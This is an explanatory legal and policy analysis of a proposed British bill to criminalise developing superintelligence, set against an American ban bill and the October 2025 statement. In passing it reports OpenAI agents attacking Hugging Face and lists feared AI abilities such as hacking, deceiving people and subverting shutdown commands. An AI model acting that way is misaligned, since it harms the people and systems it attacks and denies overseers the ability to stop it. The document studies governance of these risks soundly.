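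Hinton told ABC that people are estimating the size of the risk by instinct, that an honest range is well above 1 per cent and well below 99, and that nobody knows what number to give. He had said almost the same thing about the chance of AI taking control away from people in an earlier interview quoted by Fortune.

Such a wide range is less of a problem for Hinton's argument than it would be for an insurer. If even a few per cent is too high a chance of permanently losing control, the right decision is the same across the whole range. This will not persuade someone who would accept that chance in return for what AI might bring, and waiting does real harm. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, wrote that his father died of an illness for which doctors found a cure only a few years later. To accept Hinton's case, one must judge that such delays, repeated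 across many families, are still better than building a system that nobody may be able to stop.

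## How would the British bill that Hinton backed work?

A law has to stop people from building a superintelligence if nobody can rely on switching one off. The Sobel bill would make it a crime to work towards superintelligence in the United Kingdom, whether intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It would also forbid companies from handing AI research over to AI systems without regular human approval. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would have to monitor computing power and seek a worldwide treaty. These details come from ControlAI, not from Hinton.

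### The draft text

ControlAI's draft has 42 clauses. MPs could debate a slightly different text, because a sponsor can change a draft until Parliament prints it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion of 8 September only as "Artificial superintelligence". Private members' bills can wait some time to be printed. Parliament did not print the *Statutory Instruments Act 1946 (Amendment) Bill*, from the same session, until 28 October (UK Parliament, 2026).

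The known differences between the bill and ControlAI's draft would not affect what the bill does. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence after its introduction with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". Stan gives the bill's title without the word "Security".

The draft also contains some incorrect cross-references. Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but that clause only requires the Home Secretary to review a document, and the offence is in 13(9). Clause 18 refers to a clause 14(1) that does not exist. These errors are easy to correct but would need correcting, since a court might refuse to punish a company under a clause that names the wrong offence.

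### Intentional and reckless development

Clause 7 creates the main offence, which a person or a company can commit intentionally or recklessly. The intentional form covers activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system. Clause 3 defines such a system as one with the power to damage national security by defeating or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A laboratory that tried to build one and failed would still have committed the offence.

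Clause 7 also rules out the defences an AI company would be most likely to try. A company could not argue that the work was meant to bring benefits "of any kind", including a cure for cancer. It also could not argue that the work was incidental to research with another purpose, or that the company had followed a voluntary safety code.

The last exclusion would matter in practice because the pacing plan that Dario Amodei published five days after Hinton's remarks relies partly on safety standards that companies agree among themselves. Under the bill, following such standards would not excuse a company that was intentionally developing superintelligence, unless a law required the standards.

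The reckless form of the offence covers people who are not trying to build superintelligence but disregard the risk that they might. Under clause 8, the prosecution has to show that there was a substantial risk of developing it or helping to develop it, and that the accused gave that risk no proper thought, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. On its own this would be hard to prove, because expert witnesses could argue at length about whether a particular model had brought superintelligence any closer.

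The draft therefore makes both parts of the test easier to prove. A court must presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in one of the skills that the bill lists, such as hacking. If the developer also broke a safety regulation, and the breach was connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Both rules could apply to a company that skipped a compulsory filter on its training data and whose new model turned out to be much better at breaking into computers.

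Obeying every regulation would not guarantee an acquittal. The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company ignored warnings or test results. Extra precautions count in the company's favour only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not to manage it afterwards. For example, stopping a training run when the model's hacking scores rose would count, but constructing a very secure building to keep a superintelligence in would not. This rule fits Hinton's doubts about kill switches, though it would be harsh if someone found a reliable method of containment.

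Clause 9 makes it a separate offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system. It would apply to a British company that obtained one from abroad without helping to build it. The offence does not cover recklessness, so a company that honestly mistook a superintelligence for an ordinary model might not be liable. All these offences bind the Crown, and the draft makes no exception for the army or the intelligence services.

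### Computing power, skills and research aims

The draft covers both superintelligence and its precursors, meaning things that bring it closer, because a law against only the finished technology would give the police little to act on until it was too late. It treats computing power, AI skills and research aims differently from one another.

Clause 4 makes **computing power** the only resource that the Home Secretary must regulate from the start. The definition covers chips and systems whose main purpose is to speed up AI work, so it would leave out most home computers. Clause 12 lets the Home Secretary designate suppliers of this computing power, starting with those that have a significant share of the national supply. A designated supplier must record who its customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It must also report regularly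 on its total capacity and its largest customers. Every supplier, designated or not, must report any customer it suspects of using its chips to break the law, much as banks must report suspected money laundering.

ControlAI's draft bill uses figures on computing power to find out who might be building something dangerous, and relies on other clauses to stop them. It does not limit how much computing power anyone may buy or use. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a cap on computing power would be the obvious way to write such a limit into law. A cap is easy to check but goes out of date as engineers learn to do more with the same chips.

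**Skills** are abilities of an AI system that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. Clause 5 names four:

- breaking into computer systems;
- persuading, manipulating or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm;
- obtaining enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, staff or services;
- designing, making or obtaining dangerous technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

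A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. A model that can hack without an engineer therefore has the skill, even if its owner always keeps an engineer in charge. The manipulation skill has an exception for opinions and expression protected by the European Convention on Human Rights, presumably so that a model that persuades people to vote for someone does not count as a precursor.

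Some of the bill's wording is very broad. The dangerous technologies include "vehicles" and "robotic systems" capable of causing physical harm, which describes any car. A court would probably exclude family cars because the general wording requires a substantial risk to public safety or national security, but the list makes that harder. The financial skill might cover an AI agent that could run an online shop well enough to pay its own hosting bills. Businesses would find such an agent useful, but its maker would need legal advice on whether improving it was a crime.

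Under clause 13, the Home Secretary must write regulations that require developers to avoid material improvements in these skills. The regulations must cover the filtering of training data and ensure that training does not reward the skills. They must also deal with abilities, such as programming, that are harmless in themselves but carry over to the restricted skills. A model that gets better at finding faults in code will usually get better at exploiting them.

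Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament an assessment explaining which dangers they address, how each precaution would help and why they go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. Despite these safeguards, clause 39 lets the regulations become law unless Parliament votes against them, and breaking them can help to convict someone of an offence that carries a life sentence. Parliament would have to vote in favour of adding a fifth skill to the list.

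Clause 5 treats four skills as signs of "proximity" to superintelligence. A short list can give warning even if blocking the skills on it would not prevent a disaster. Hinton's view that there are too many routes to disaster for people to block them all is therefore a weaker objection to the clause. It would be a strong one if the drafters expected to make a superintelligence harmless by removing the four skills.

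**Research aims** are goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if someone reached them. The draft calls them "accelerants". Clause 6 requires the Home Secretary to list one, automated AI research, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". This work includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data, setting up rewards and designing AI chips.

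A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human specified or approved these before each important stage. Clause 14 makes it an offence to engage in such research intentionally. The prosecution would not have to prove that the accused wanted superintelligence or that the research had brought it nearer.

### Why the bill reaches further than its title

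The bill would affect laboratories as soon as the regulations were in place, although its title refers to a kind of system that nobody has built. This is because clause 7 counts some ordinary work as "facilitating" superintelligence, including automated AI research and activities designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill.

A security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks so that it can tell them what to fix. If the model can work independently, the company is trying to improve a listed skill, even though it may never have thought about superintelligence, and the benefit to its clients is no defence. A court might require some connection with superintelligence before convicting, since clause 7 is about facilitating "the development of an ASI system" (ASI is the draft's abbreviation for artificial superintelligence). But under the draft, activities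 designed to facilitate superintelligence "include" efforts to improve a listed skill, so the company would be unwise to rely on a court requiring that connection.

One reason to draft the bill this way is that OpenAI's agents had already shown the first skill on the list, hacking, when they attacked Hugging Face. A ban that did not cover hacking skill until a system could defeat the armed forces would leave out the best warning available. But the same skill is among the most useful for defending computers, and clause 7 makes no allowance for that.

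The ban on automated AI research would probably affect more people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, says that AI systems are already increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

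This doesn't prove that these companies would be breaking clause 14, because an engineer can ship eight times as much code and still approve every stage of the work. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which leaves scientists involved. Anthropic says no system can yet design and develop its successor fully autonomously. But the bill would also apply to work that is well short of fully autonomous. For example, if a researcher sets a model to work on Friday evening and on Monday reads the results of five rounds of experiments that the model chose itself, the researcher has approved only the first round.

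Companies could respond by adding human approvals. Under clause 5, human involvement in a listed skill does not count if it is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 has no such wording, so a company might satisfy it by paying someone to approve experiments that they barely understood. To prevent this, Parliament would have to copy the stricter wording into clause 6.

The bill would also hinder safety research, because clause 6 covers research into "evaluation methods", which includes tests for dangerous behaviour, and has no exemption for work that makes AI safer. A laboratory that let AI systems choose their own experiments to find flaws in other models could commit the same offence as one that let them build a more powerful model. The drafters may have left out an exemption because they feared, reasonably, that companies would label everything as safety research. But if scientists ever learn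 to control superintelligence, they may well do it with the help of automated research, which the bill would slow.

The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, and the core ban on trying to build superintelligence would apply from then. The listed skills and automated AI research would be covered only once the Home Secretary specifies them in regulations. The Home Secretary "must" make those regulations, but the draft sets no deadline for them, as it does for the whistleblowing rules, which are due within six months. A reluctant minister could leave the widest parts of the law unused for some time.

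The October 2025 statement left all these choices open. The bill goes further than Zvi Mowshowitz's narrow reading of the statement, and someone could sign the statement in good faith and still find clause 14 excessive.

### Penalties and powers

The heaviest penalties apply equally to someone who builds a superintelligence and to someone who automates AI research.

| Offence or breach | Clauses | Maximum penalty |
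|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | 7–9, 17 | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Automated AI research | 14, 18 | The same |
| Breaking the regulations on skills | 13, 20 | A fine that the Home Secretary sets by regulation |
| Hiding or falsifying information | 19 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
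| Obstructing an inspector or defying a notice | 25–30 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| A supplier's failure to keep records or report | 12, 21 | A proportionate civil penalty |

Under clause 17, judges sentencing an offender would have to consider how much control the person had, whether they were a senior decision-maker, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated. A chief executive who ordered the work could expect a far longer sentence than a junior engineer.

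The junior engineer could still be guilty, though, because under clause 22 anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence also commits that offence. An individual has a defence only if they can show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part, that they could not reasonably have known they were taking part, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what was happening and kept quiet would have no defence.

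That gives staff a strong reason to report what they see, and clause 24 is meant to make reporting safe. Within six months of royal assent, the Home Secretary must set up anonymous channels to the authorities, apply the existing legal protections for whistleblowers and make retaliation a crime. People who report in good faith, and who took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, would be immune from prosecution "under this Part". But clause 24 is in Part 4, which deals with enforcement, while the offences that carry life imprisonment are in Parts 2 and 3, so read literally, the immunity would not cover them. This is probably another slip, but an engineer would want it fixed before reporting a breach. Clause 23 also requires a scheme to encourage companies to report their own accidents.

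If a court convicts, it must order the forfeiture of the relevant models, data, code, hardware and research records, along with all copies, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. The most important item is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model again. A company that was only fined would still have the illegal model. The draft is less clear about what happens if the offence was automated research and no superintelligence exists. It defines the items by their connection with "the development, training, testing, deployment or operation of an ASI system". This includes partially trained models, but a company could argue that its ordinary model was never going to become a superintelligence.

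The Home Secretary could also act long before a trial. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy documents and make a company let them test its AI systems. They could order the company not to watch or record the tests. The draft gives no reason for this, but the obvious one is that a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Inspectors could visit companies with duties under the precursor rules even if they didn't suspect them of anything.

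This would be a large change from current practice. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, complained in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that the government's AI Security Institute only evaluates models whose makers agree to it. The bill does not name the institute as its enforcer, but clause 31 would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public body. Sobel had already suggested the institute for such a role in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The institute would have to change a good deal to take on that role, and company staff may be less open with researchers who could help send them to prison.

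A suspension notice can order a company to stop its work if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that the work might contribute to superintelligence and that the company has broken the law or is likely to. The draft sets no maximum length for a notice and provides no right of appeal, although a company could presumably seek judicial review. These seem serious omissions, because a two-year notice could put an innocent company out of business.

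Emergency directions, under clause 29, have tighter limits. They are for cases where a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security, even if the company has obeyed every rule. A direction can last up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons. Sobel's earlier "kill switch" amendment, which ControlAI also promoted, was for data centres. Clause 29 applies to whoever developed or operates the dangerous system, so it might not cover a data centre that only rented out the computers. If the developer were abroad or refused to respond, the government might then be unable to get the system switched off.

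### The treaty duty and the limits of British law

Clause 32 requires the Home Secretary to seek an agreement that would prohibit superintelligence worldwide and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, allow more countries to join later and let members take measures to induce others to join, which could presumably mean trade restrictions. No British law can oblige China or the United States to sign, and Sobel admitted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement". He thought it would at least force the government to face the problem.

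To ensure that ministers actually pursue diplomacy, clause 33 requires Britain to convene or co-convene at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. Britain must also work with the governments of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The draft lets the Home Secretary decide which other countries to work with. It does not name China, though a treaty without China could hardly be worldwide. An annual report to Parliament must describe the meetings and any progress.

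Clause 34 would also require the government to plan what the armed forces, police and intelligence services would do if someone developed a superintelligence, in Britain or elsewhere, and to test those plans with exercises every six months. Clause 3 defines a superintelligence by its ability to get past those same bodies, so it is hard to see what the plans could contain. They might be more useful earlier, while a system's skills were still approaching a dangerous level.

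The criminal offences apply mostly to work done in the United Kingdom. Under clause 38, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A British engineer who worked on superintelligence entirely in California would therefore commit no offence, but an American company that did a substantial part of the work in London would, as would managers in California who directed the London work.

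Developers could not necessarily avoid the bill by moving their computers abroad. If researchers in London designed the experiments and ran them on chips in Norway, much of the technical and organisational work would still be in Britain. The case is harder if a London board only approved the budget for an American project. Clause 38 lets a court consider funding and governance decisions when deciding who controlled an activity, but the activity itself must still have a substantial British part, and one board vote probably isn't enough.

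### A worked example

A hypothetical London laboratory had a worldwide turnover of £40 billion last year. It gives one of its models a large amount of computing power and asks it to find better ways of training the next model. The model chooses an experiment, runs it, studies the results and chooses another. Engineers read a summary each week, but nobody approves the experiments in advance. In this example, Parliament has passed the bill as drafted, apart from the slips, and the Home Secretary has made the necessary regulations.

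The work is in Britain, so clause 38 does not prevent the bill from applying. Clause 6 covers the choice of training methods and experimental designs, and the model does a substantial part of that work. It has material autonomy because it chooses the methods and no human approves them before each important stage. Weekly summaries don't change this because they arrive afterwards.

The laboratory set this up on purpose, so it has committed the offence in clause 14. Its best defence might rest on the bill's wording. Clause 6 defines automated AI research as an "objective", and clause 14 forbids "activities falling within the description" of one. The laboratory could argue that it was only using a model that could already do research, and was not pursuing the objective of enabling models to do it. A court would probably reject this, because giving the model a budget and the freedom to act plainly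 enables it to do the research.

The prosecution could also charge the laboratory under clause 7, which counts automated AI research as facilitating superintelligence. The laboratory could not defend itself by saying that it hoped to cure diseases or that it had followed its own published safety policy. Executives who approved the project could face life imprisonment, and engineers who knew about it could be guilty too. In the meantime, the Home Secretary could send inspectors and stop the experiments with a suspension notice.

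The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million and 10 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous business year:

£40 billion × 10% = £4 billion

If the laboratory carries on, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover:

£40 billion ÷ 365 = about £109.6 million a day

£109.6 million × 5% = about £5.5 million a day

A hundred days would add roughly £550 million, and a full year would add £2 billion. These are upper limits, and a court could impose much less, but they are very high by the standards of AI law. The European Union's AI Act limits fines on the makers of general-purpose models to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this laboratory, that limit would be about £1.2 billion. California's law on advanced models caps fines at $1 million per violation.

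The laboratory could have avoided all this by having a qualified person approve each important stage before it began. These approvals would slow its work somewhat, which is more or less the purpose of the clause.

The £18 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below £180 million, because 10 per cent of their turnover is less than £18 million. A start-up with a turnover of £30 million could have to pay £18 million, or 60 per cent of a year's sales, rather than the £3 million that the percentage alone would give. Its daily fine would be at most about £4,100.

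However, turnover is an odd measure for this industry, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and spend them on chips before it has sold anything. Such a laboratory's fine could not exceed £18 million, and its daily fine, at 5 per cent of turnover, would be zero. The possible prison sentences and the loss of its model would matter far more to it than the fines.

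## Do the two calls mean the same thing by superintelligence?

The London laboratory in that example could face a £4 billion fine without a court deciding whether it had built a superintelligence, or what one is. The two calls differ on what counts as a superintelligence. The preamble to the October 2025 statement describes a system that outperforms people, while the Sobel bill describes one that can defeat the British state. Many systems would meet both descriptions, but some would meet only one.

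Politicians use the word more loosely. In a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under that usage, banning superintelligence would mean banning AI.

### The October statement and the Sobel bill

The sentence that Hinton signed does not define superintelligence, but its preamble does in passing, when it says that AI companies hope to build a system that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a very high bar, because to outperform "all humans" the system must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best translator at translation. "Significantly" rules out a narrow win, and "essentially all" allows only a few exceptions. *An International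 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that sets a similar bar.

Hardin's launch release sets a lower threshold than the preamble, because it requires only better performance at "most" cognitive tasks and leaves out "significantly". A system that beat every human at 60 per cent of tasks would count as superintelligence under the release but not under the preamble. AI systems improve unevenly, so one could meet the release's definition well before it met the preamble's.

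Neither version explains how to count tasks. Mathematics could be one task or several thousand, so "60 per cent of tasks" has no exact meaning without a list of them. Prosecutors would need such a list to enforce a ban, though a public statement can do without one.

Clause 3 of the Sobel bill avoids the counting problem. ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services "and" the police. Despite the "and", getting past one of them would probably be enough if the damage to national security was serious, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 plural words in British legislation normally include the singular.

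Clause 3 does not mention intelligence or compare the system's performance with a person's. Clause 2 counts anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify as an AI system, which would include a good spam filter. The bill therefore distinguishes a superintelligence from other AI systems only by how much harm it could do to the state.

This makes the definition depend on the state's defences as well as on the system. If the police and the intelligence services secured their networks better, an unchanged system might stop counting as a superintelligence. Budget cuts could have the opposite effect. The clause also refers only to British security, so the worldwide treaty that the bill asks ministers to seek would need a different definition.

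On 7 September, Hinton spoke of an AI more intelligent than us, which is how the preamble identifies superintelligence, and warned that people could lose control of it, which is closer to the test in clause 3. He treats the danger as a further claim about superintelligence that might turn out to be false, whereas the bill makes it part of the definition.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an American bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas. They announced it on 3 September 2026, four days before Hinton's remarks, and introduced it on 23 September. Unlike the October statement, the bill would make the prohibition permanent, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

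Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests. The performance test covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The takeover test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

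The bill itself has a narrower performance test, which requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Matching people is no longer enough, nor is beating them across a broad range of domains or tasks that falls short of most. The takeover test now covers destroying humanity as well as disempowering it.

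The sponsors had good reason to drop "match". On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. An AGI matches people by definition, so if Brockman was right, Astra would have counted as a superintelligence under the summary's definition.

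The bill would also pause work on advanced AI at once. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, defines advanced AI as systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to pick out models that may pose systemic risks. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will reach it. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each of which manages 400 trillion useful operations a second:

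10,000 × 400 trillion = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The company could train a model for four weeks and remain just under the threshold.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

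Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The British maximum is life. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", a phrase from the summary that usually means forced dissolution.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill on the grounds that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

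### Three hypothetical systems

The definitions classify three imaginary systems differently. The first can only break into computers, but does it well enough to disable police and intelligence networks for weeks. The second beats every human at nearly every task, but runs on a machine with no network connection in a locked building. The third is about as good as a competent professional at many kinds of work, but no better.

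| System | October 2025 preamble | Sobel bill, clause 3 | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking system | No | Yes | Possibly, under the takeover test |
| Isolated superhuman system | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| System that equals skilled people | No | Probably not, unless many copies count together | Yes in the summary; in the bill, it depends which humans count |

**The hacking system** does not meet the preamble's definition because breaking into computers is only one kind of task. Clause 3 covers it because it could "render ineffective" the police. Calling such a system "superintelligence" is odd, but banning it is a defensible aim for a law, since a government that cannot communicate with its police is in serious trouble even if the software does everything else badly.

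Clause 3, unlike the list of skills in clause 5, does not require a system to act independently. A tool that human hackers had to steer at every step could therefore count as a superintelligence under clause 3 without having the skill that is supposed to give warning of one. The drafters surely did not intend this gap, and they could close it by adding the word "independently" to clause 3.

Under the American bill, the hacking system fails the performance test. Whether it passes the takeover test depends on how much weight a court gives the summary's reference to "undermining" the government. It probably shouldn't pass, because a few weeks of chaos in Washington would not disempower humanity, and a system that can only break into computers could not plan a takeover. But the bill also bans systems with certain warning traits, including hacking, so the system would be illegal anyway.

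**The isolated system** is a superintelligence under both performance tests, since neither depends on where a system runs. Whether it meets clause 3 depends on how "can" is read. One could argue that a system in a locked building, with no connection to anything outside, cannot damage national security. The counterargument is that the lock doesn't change the system's capabilities, and someone could carry the model out on a drive. The system might also persuade one of the operators who read its output to help it.

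The prosecution has the better argument. Clause 8 gives a developer accused of recklessness no credit for secure buildings, so it would be strange if the same precautions kept the system from counting as a superintelligence. But clause 8 applies only to recklessness, so Parliament would do better to settle the point in clause 3. If the defence won, the bill would allow a company to build a superintelligence and keep it in its own data centre, which the October statement would forbid.

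**The system that equals skilled people** is clearly not a superintelligence under the preamble. A single copy would not qualify under clause 3 either, since one competent hacker does not usually defeat a state. But a company with enough chips could run a hundred thousand copies around the clock, and the draft does not specify whether "an AI system" means one copy or all of them working together. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, shows that this is a practical question. If a court counted the copies as one system, a merely competent model could become a superintelligence when its owner bought more chips.

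The American summary covers this system because it "matches" people. The bill requires a system to beat people, so whether it covers this one depends on which people are meant. The preamble compares a superintelligence with "all humans", whereas the American definition, as Stan and Cappelletti report it, refers only to human performance. Most people are unskilled in most fields, so a system that equals professionals at drafting leases, reading X-rays or finding faults in large programs easily beats the average person.

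If the definition compares AI with an ordinary person, dropping "match" changes very little, and the permanent ban might already cover the best models in use. If it compares AI with the best human in each field, the American performance test is close to the one in Hardin's release. Adding the word "all" would settle which comparison is meant, and would probably matter more than any other single word in the definition.

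### The objection that nobody can see the line

A more basic problem is that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, and better wording would not fix that. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average, but they mostly discover its particular abilities by testing it afterwards. They would therefore learn that they had broken a law against developing superintelligence only after they had trained the model.

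*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against definitions based on the final harm. If a law defines the forbidden system as one that causes human extinction, it cannot apply until everyone who could enforce it is dead. The post recommends defining such systems by the features that lead to the harm, such as capabilities, thresholds and risk factors.

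This criticism applies only partly to Clause 3 and the American takeover test, because they depend on what a system could do, not on what it has done. But a regulator cannot directly test whether a system could overthrow the government. The evidence in court would be indirect, perhaps scores on hacking tests and the results of military exercises, and each side would call its own experts.

Performance is easier to test, and a different American bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government test it. The text on Congress.wiki describes a programme to give Congress data for regulating AI. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Department of Energy would have to set up the programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would run classified tests, with outside assessors where feasible, in which specialists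 attack a system as a skilled person trying to misuse it would. It would also help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods. This criterion would exclude the hacking tool that needs a human at every step. But a developer could not use it to predict what the next training run will produce, because a system can't be tested until it exists.

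Lawmakers could respond by defining superintelligence broadly enough to cover any dangerous system, but that invites the opposite complaint. In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw AI already in use. Schlangen objects less to the bill's definition of superintelligence than to its list of six "precursor" characteristics, described as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, including for use inside a company.

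One of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would ban today's models. According to Roll Call, Casar also mentioned systems that deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

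Schlangen acknowledges that "greatly accelerate" leaves some room for argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. People could disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. But the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" research, with no qualification. Its criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so a company might be guilty even if it didn't intend to give its model any of these traits.

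In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The American bill's list of six traits reduces that risk, since "could lead to" superintelligence would be far too vague by itself. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can read a vague offence narrowly. A developer would not know how narrowly until a court decided a case.

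### How far precursor rules answer it

Supporters of either bill can reply that precursor rules exist because nobody can tell in advance where the line is. Drink-driving laws work the same way. No one can say which drink will cause a crash, so the law sets a blood alcohol limit and punishes drivers who exceed it, including those who would have got home safely.

This is a good answer to the complaint that people can't tell where the line is. It does not answer the complaint that the ban is too broad, and it can make the ban broader, because every precursor adds something to it. A drink-driving limit is acceptable partly because people can check whether they are over it and partly because it doesn't restrict sober drivers. The two bills differ in how well they meet each of these conditions.

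The American bill is too broad. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He may be right about a program that only reads scans, but the leading general-purpose models can do several of the things on the bill's list, and the bill sets no minimum for how well they must do them. On a literal reading, for example, a model that bluffs at poker counts as deceiving humans.

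Schlangen is therefore right about what the bill would do, but that does not show the bill is wrong. Governments have banned products that millions of people were using, such as leaded petrol. But the sponsors cannot defend a ban on current models merely by pointing out how dangerous a superintelligence would be. They have to argue that current models are too dangerous themselves, or that nobody can safely keep them while preventing the next step. Their description of what today's models can do is a start on that argument. That description also means the bill's name understates its reach.

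The Sobel bill is more carefully drafted on skills, because it restricts improving them rather than having them. A company could keep running a model that already hacks well, unless the Home Secretary issued an emergency direction. Under clause 13, an improvement is "material" if, on the evidence available at the time, an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The Home Secretary can also prescribe tests and thresholds, which count as evidence but are not conclusive. A developer could therefore compare a new model with the old one and get a reasonable idea of whether the improvement was material. Before training, when no comparison is possible, it would at least know which precautions the regulations required.

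Automated AI research is the exception. The British draft bans it outright, however little progress it produces, so on this point the objection about AI already in use applies to the British draft too. The draft does at least define automated research at length. According to Schlangen, the American bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. This may matter beyond that bill, because Casar has since proposed a shorter one aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and when asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September text.

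Even the British test for skills has gaps. A company could improve a model's hacking ability in ten steps, each too small for an expert to call meaningful, and end up with a far more dangerous model. The regulations could close this gap by fixing a starting point for the comparison, but the draft does not require them to.

Newcomers would have the opposite problem. The test is whether "the AI system's capacity" increases, so a start-up that trained its model to hack as well as an established rival's would be making a material improvement, even though the rival could keep selling a model that already had the same skill. A rule that compared each new model with the best one already available would treat the two companies more equally, but it would also let every developer in the country catch up with the most dangerous system in use.

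## What would have to happen before a ban could be lifted?

Under the October 2025 statement, anyone who wanted Parliament or Congress to lift a ban would have to show broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The Sobel bill sets no conditions for lifting a ban, so they would only have to persuade Parliament to change the law.

### The missing end date

No clause in ControlAI's 42-clause draft bill sets an end date for the ban or lets a minister license an exception. Only orders to particular companies, such as suspension notices, expire. The Home Secretary could loosen the precautions developers must take over the listed skills, but the criminal offences would stay in force until Parliament passed another Act.

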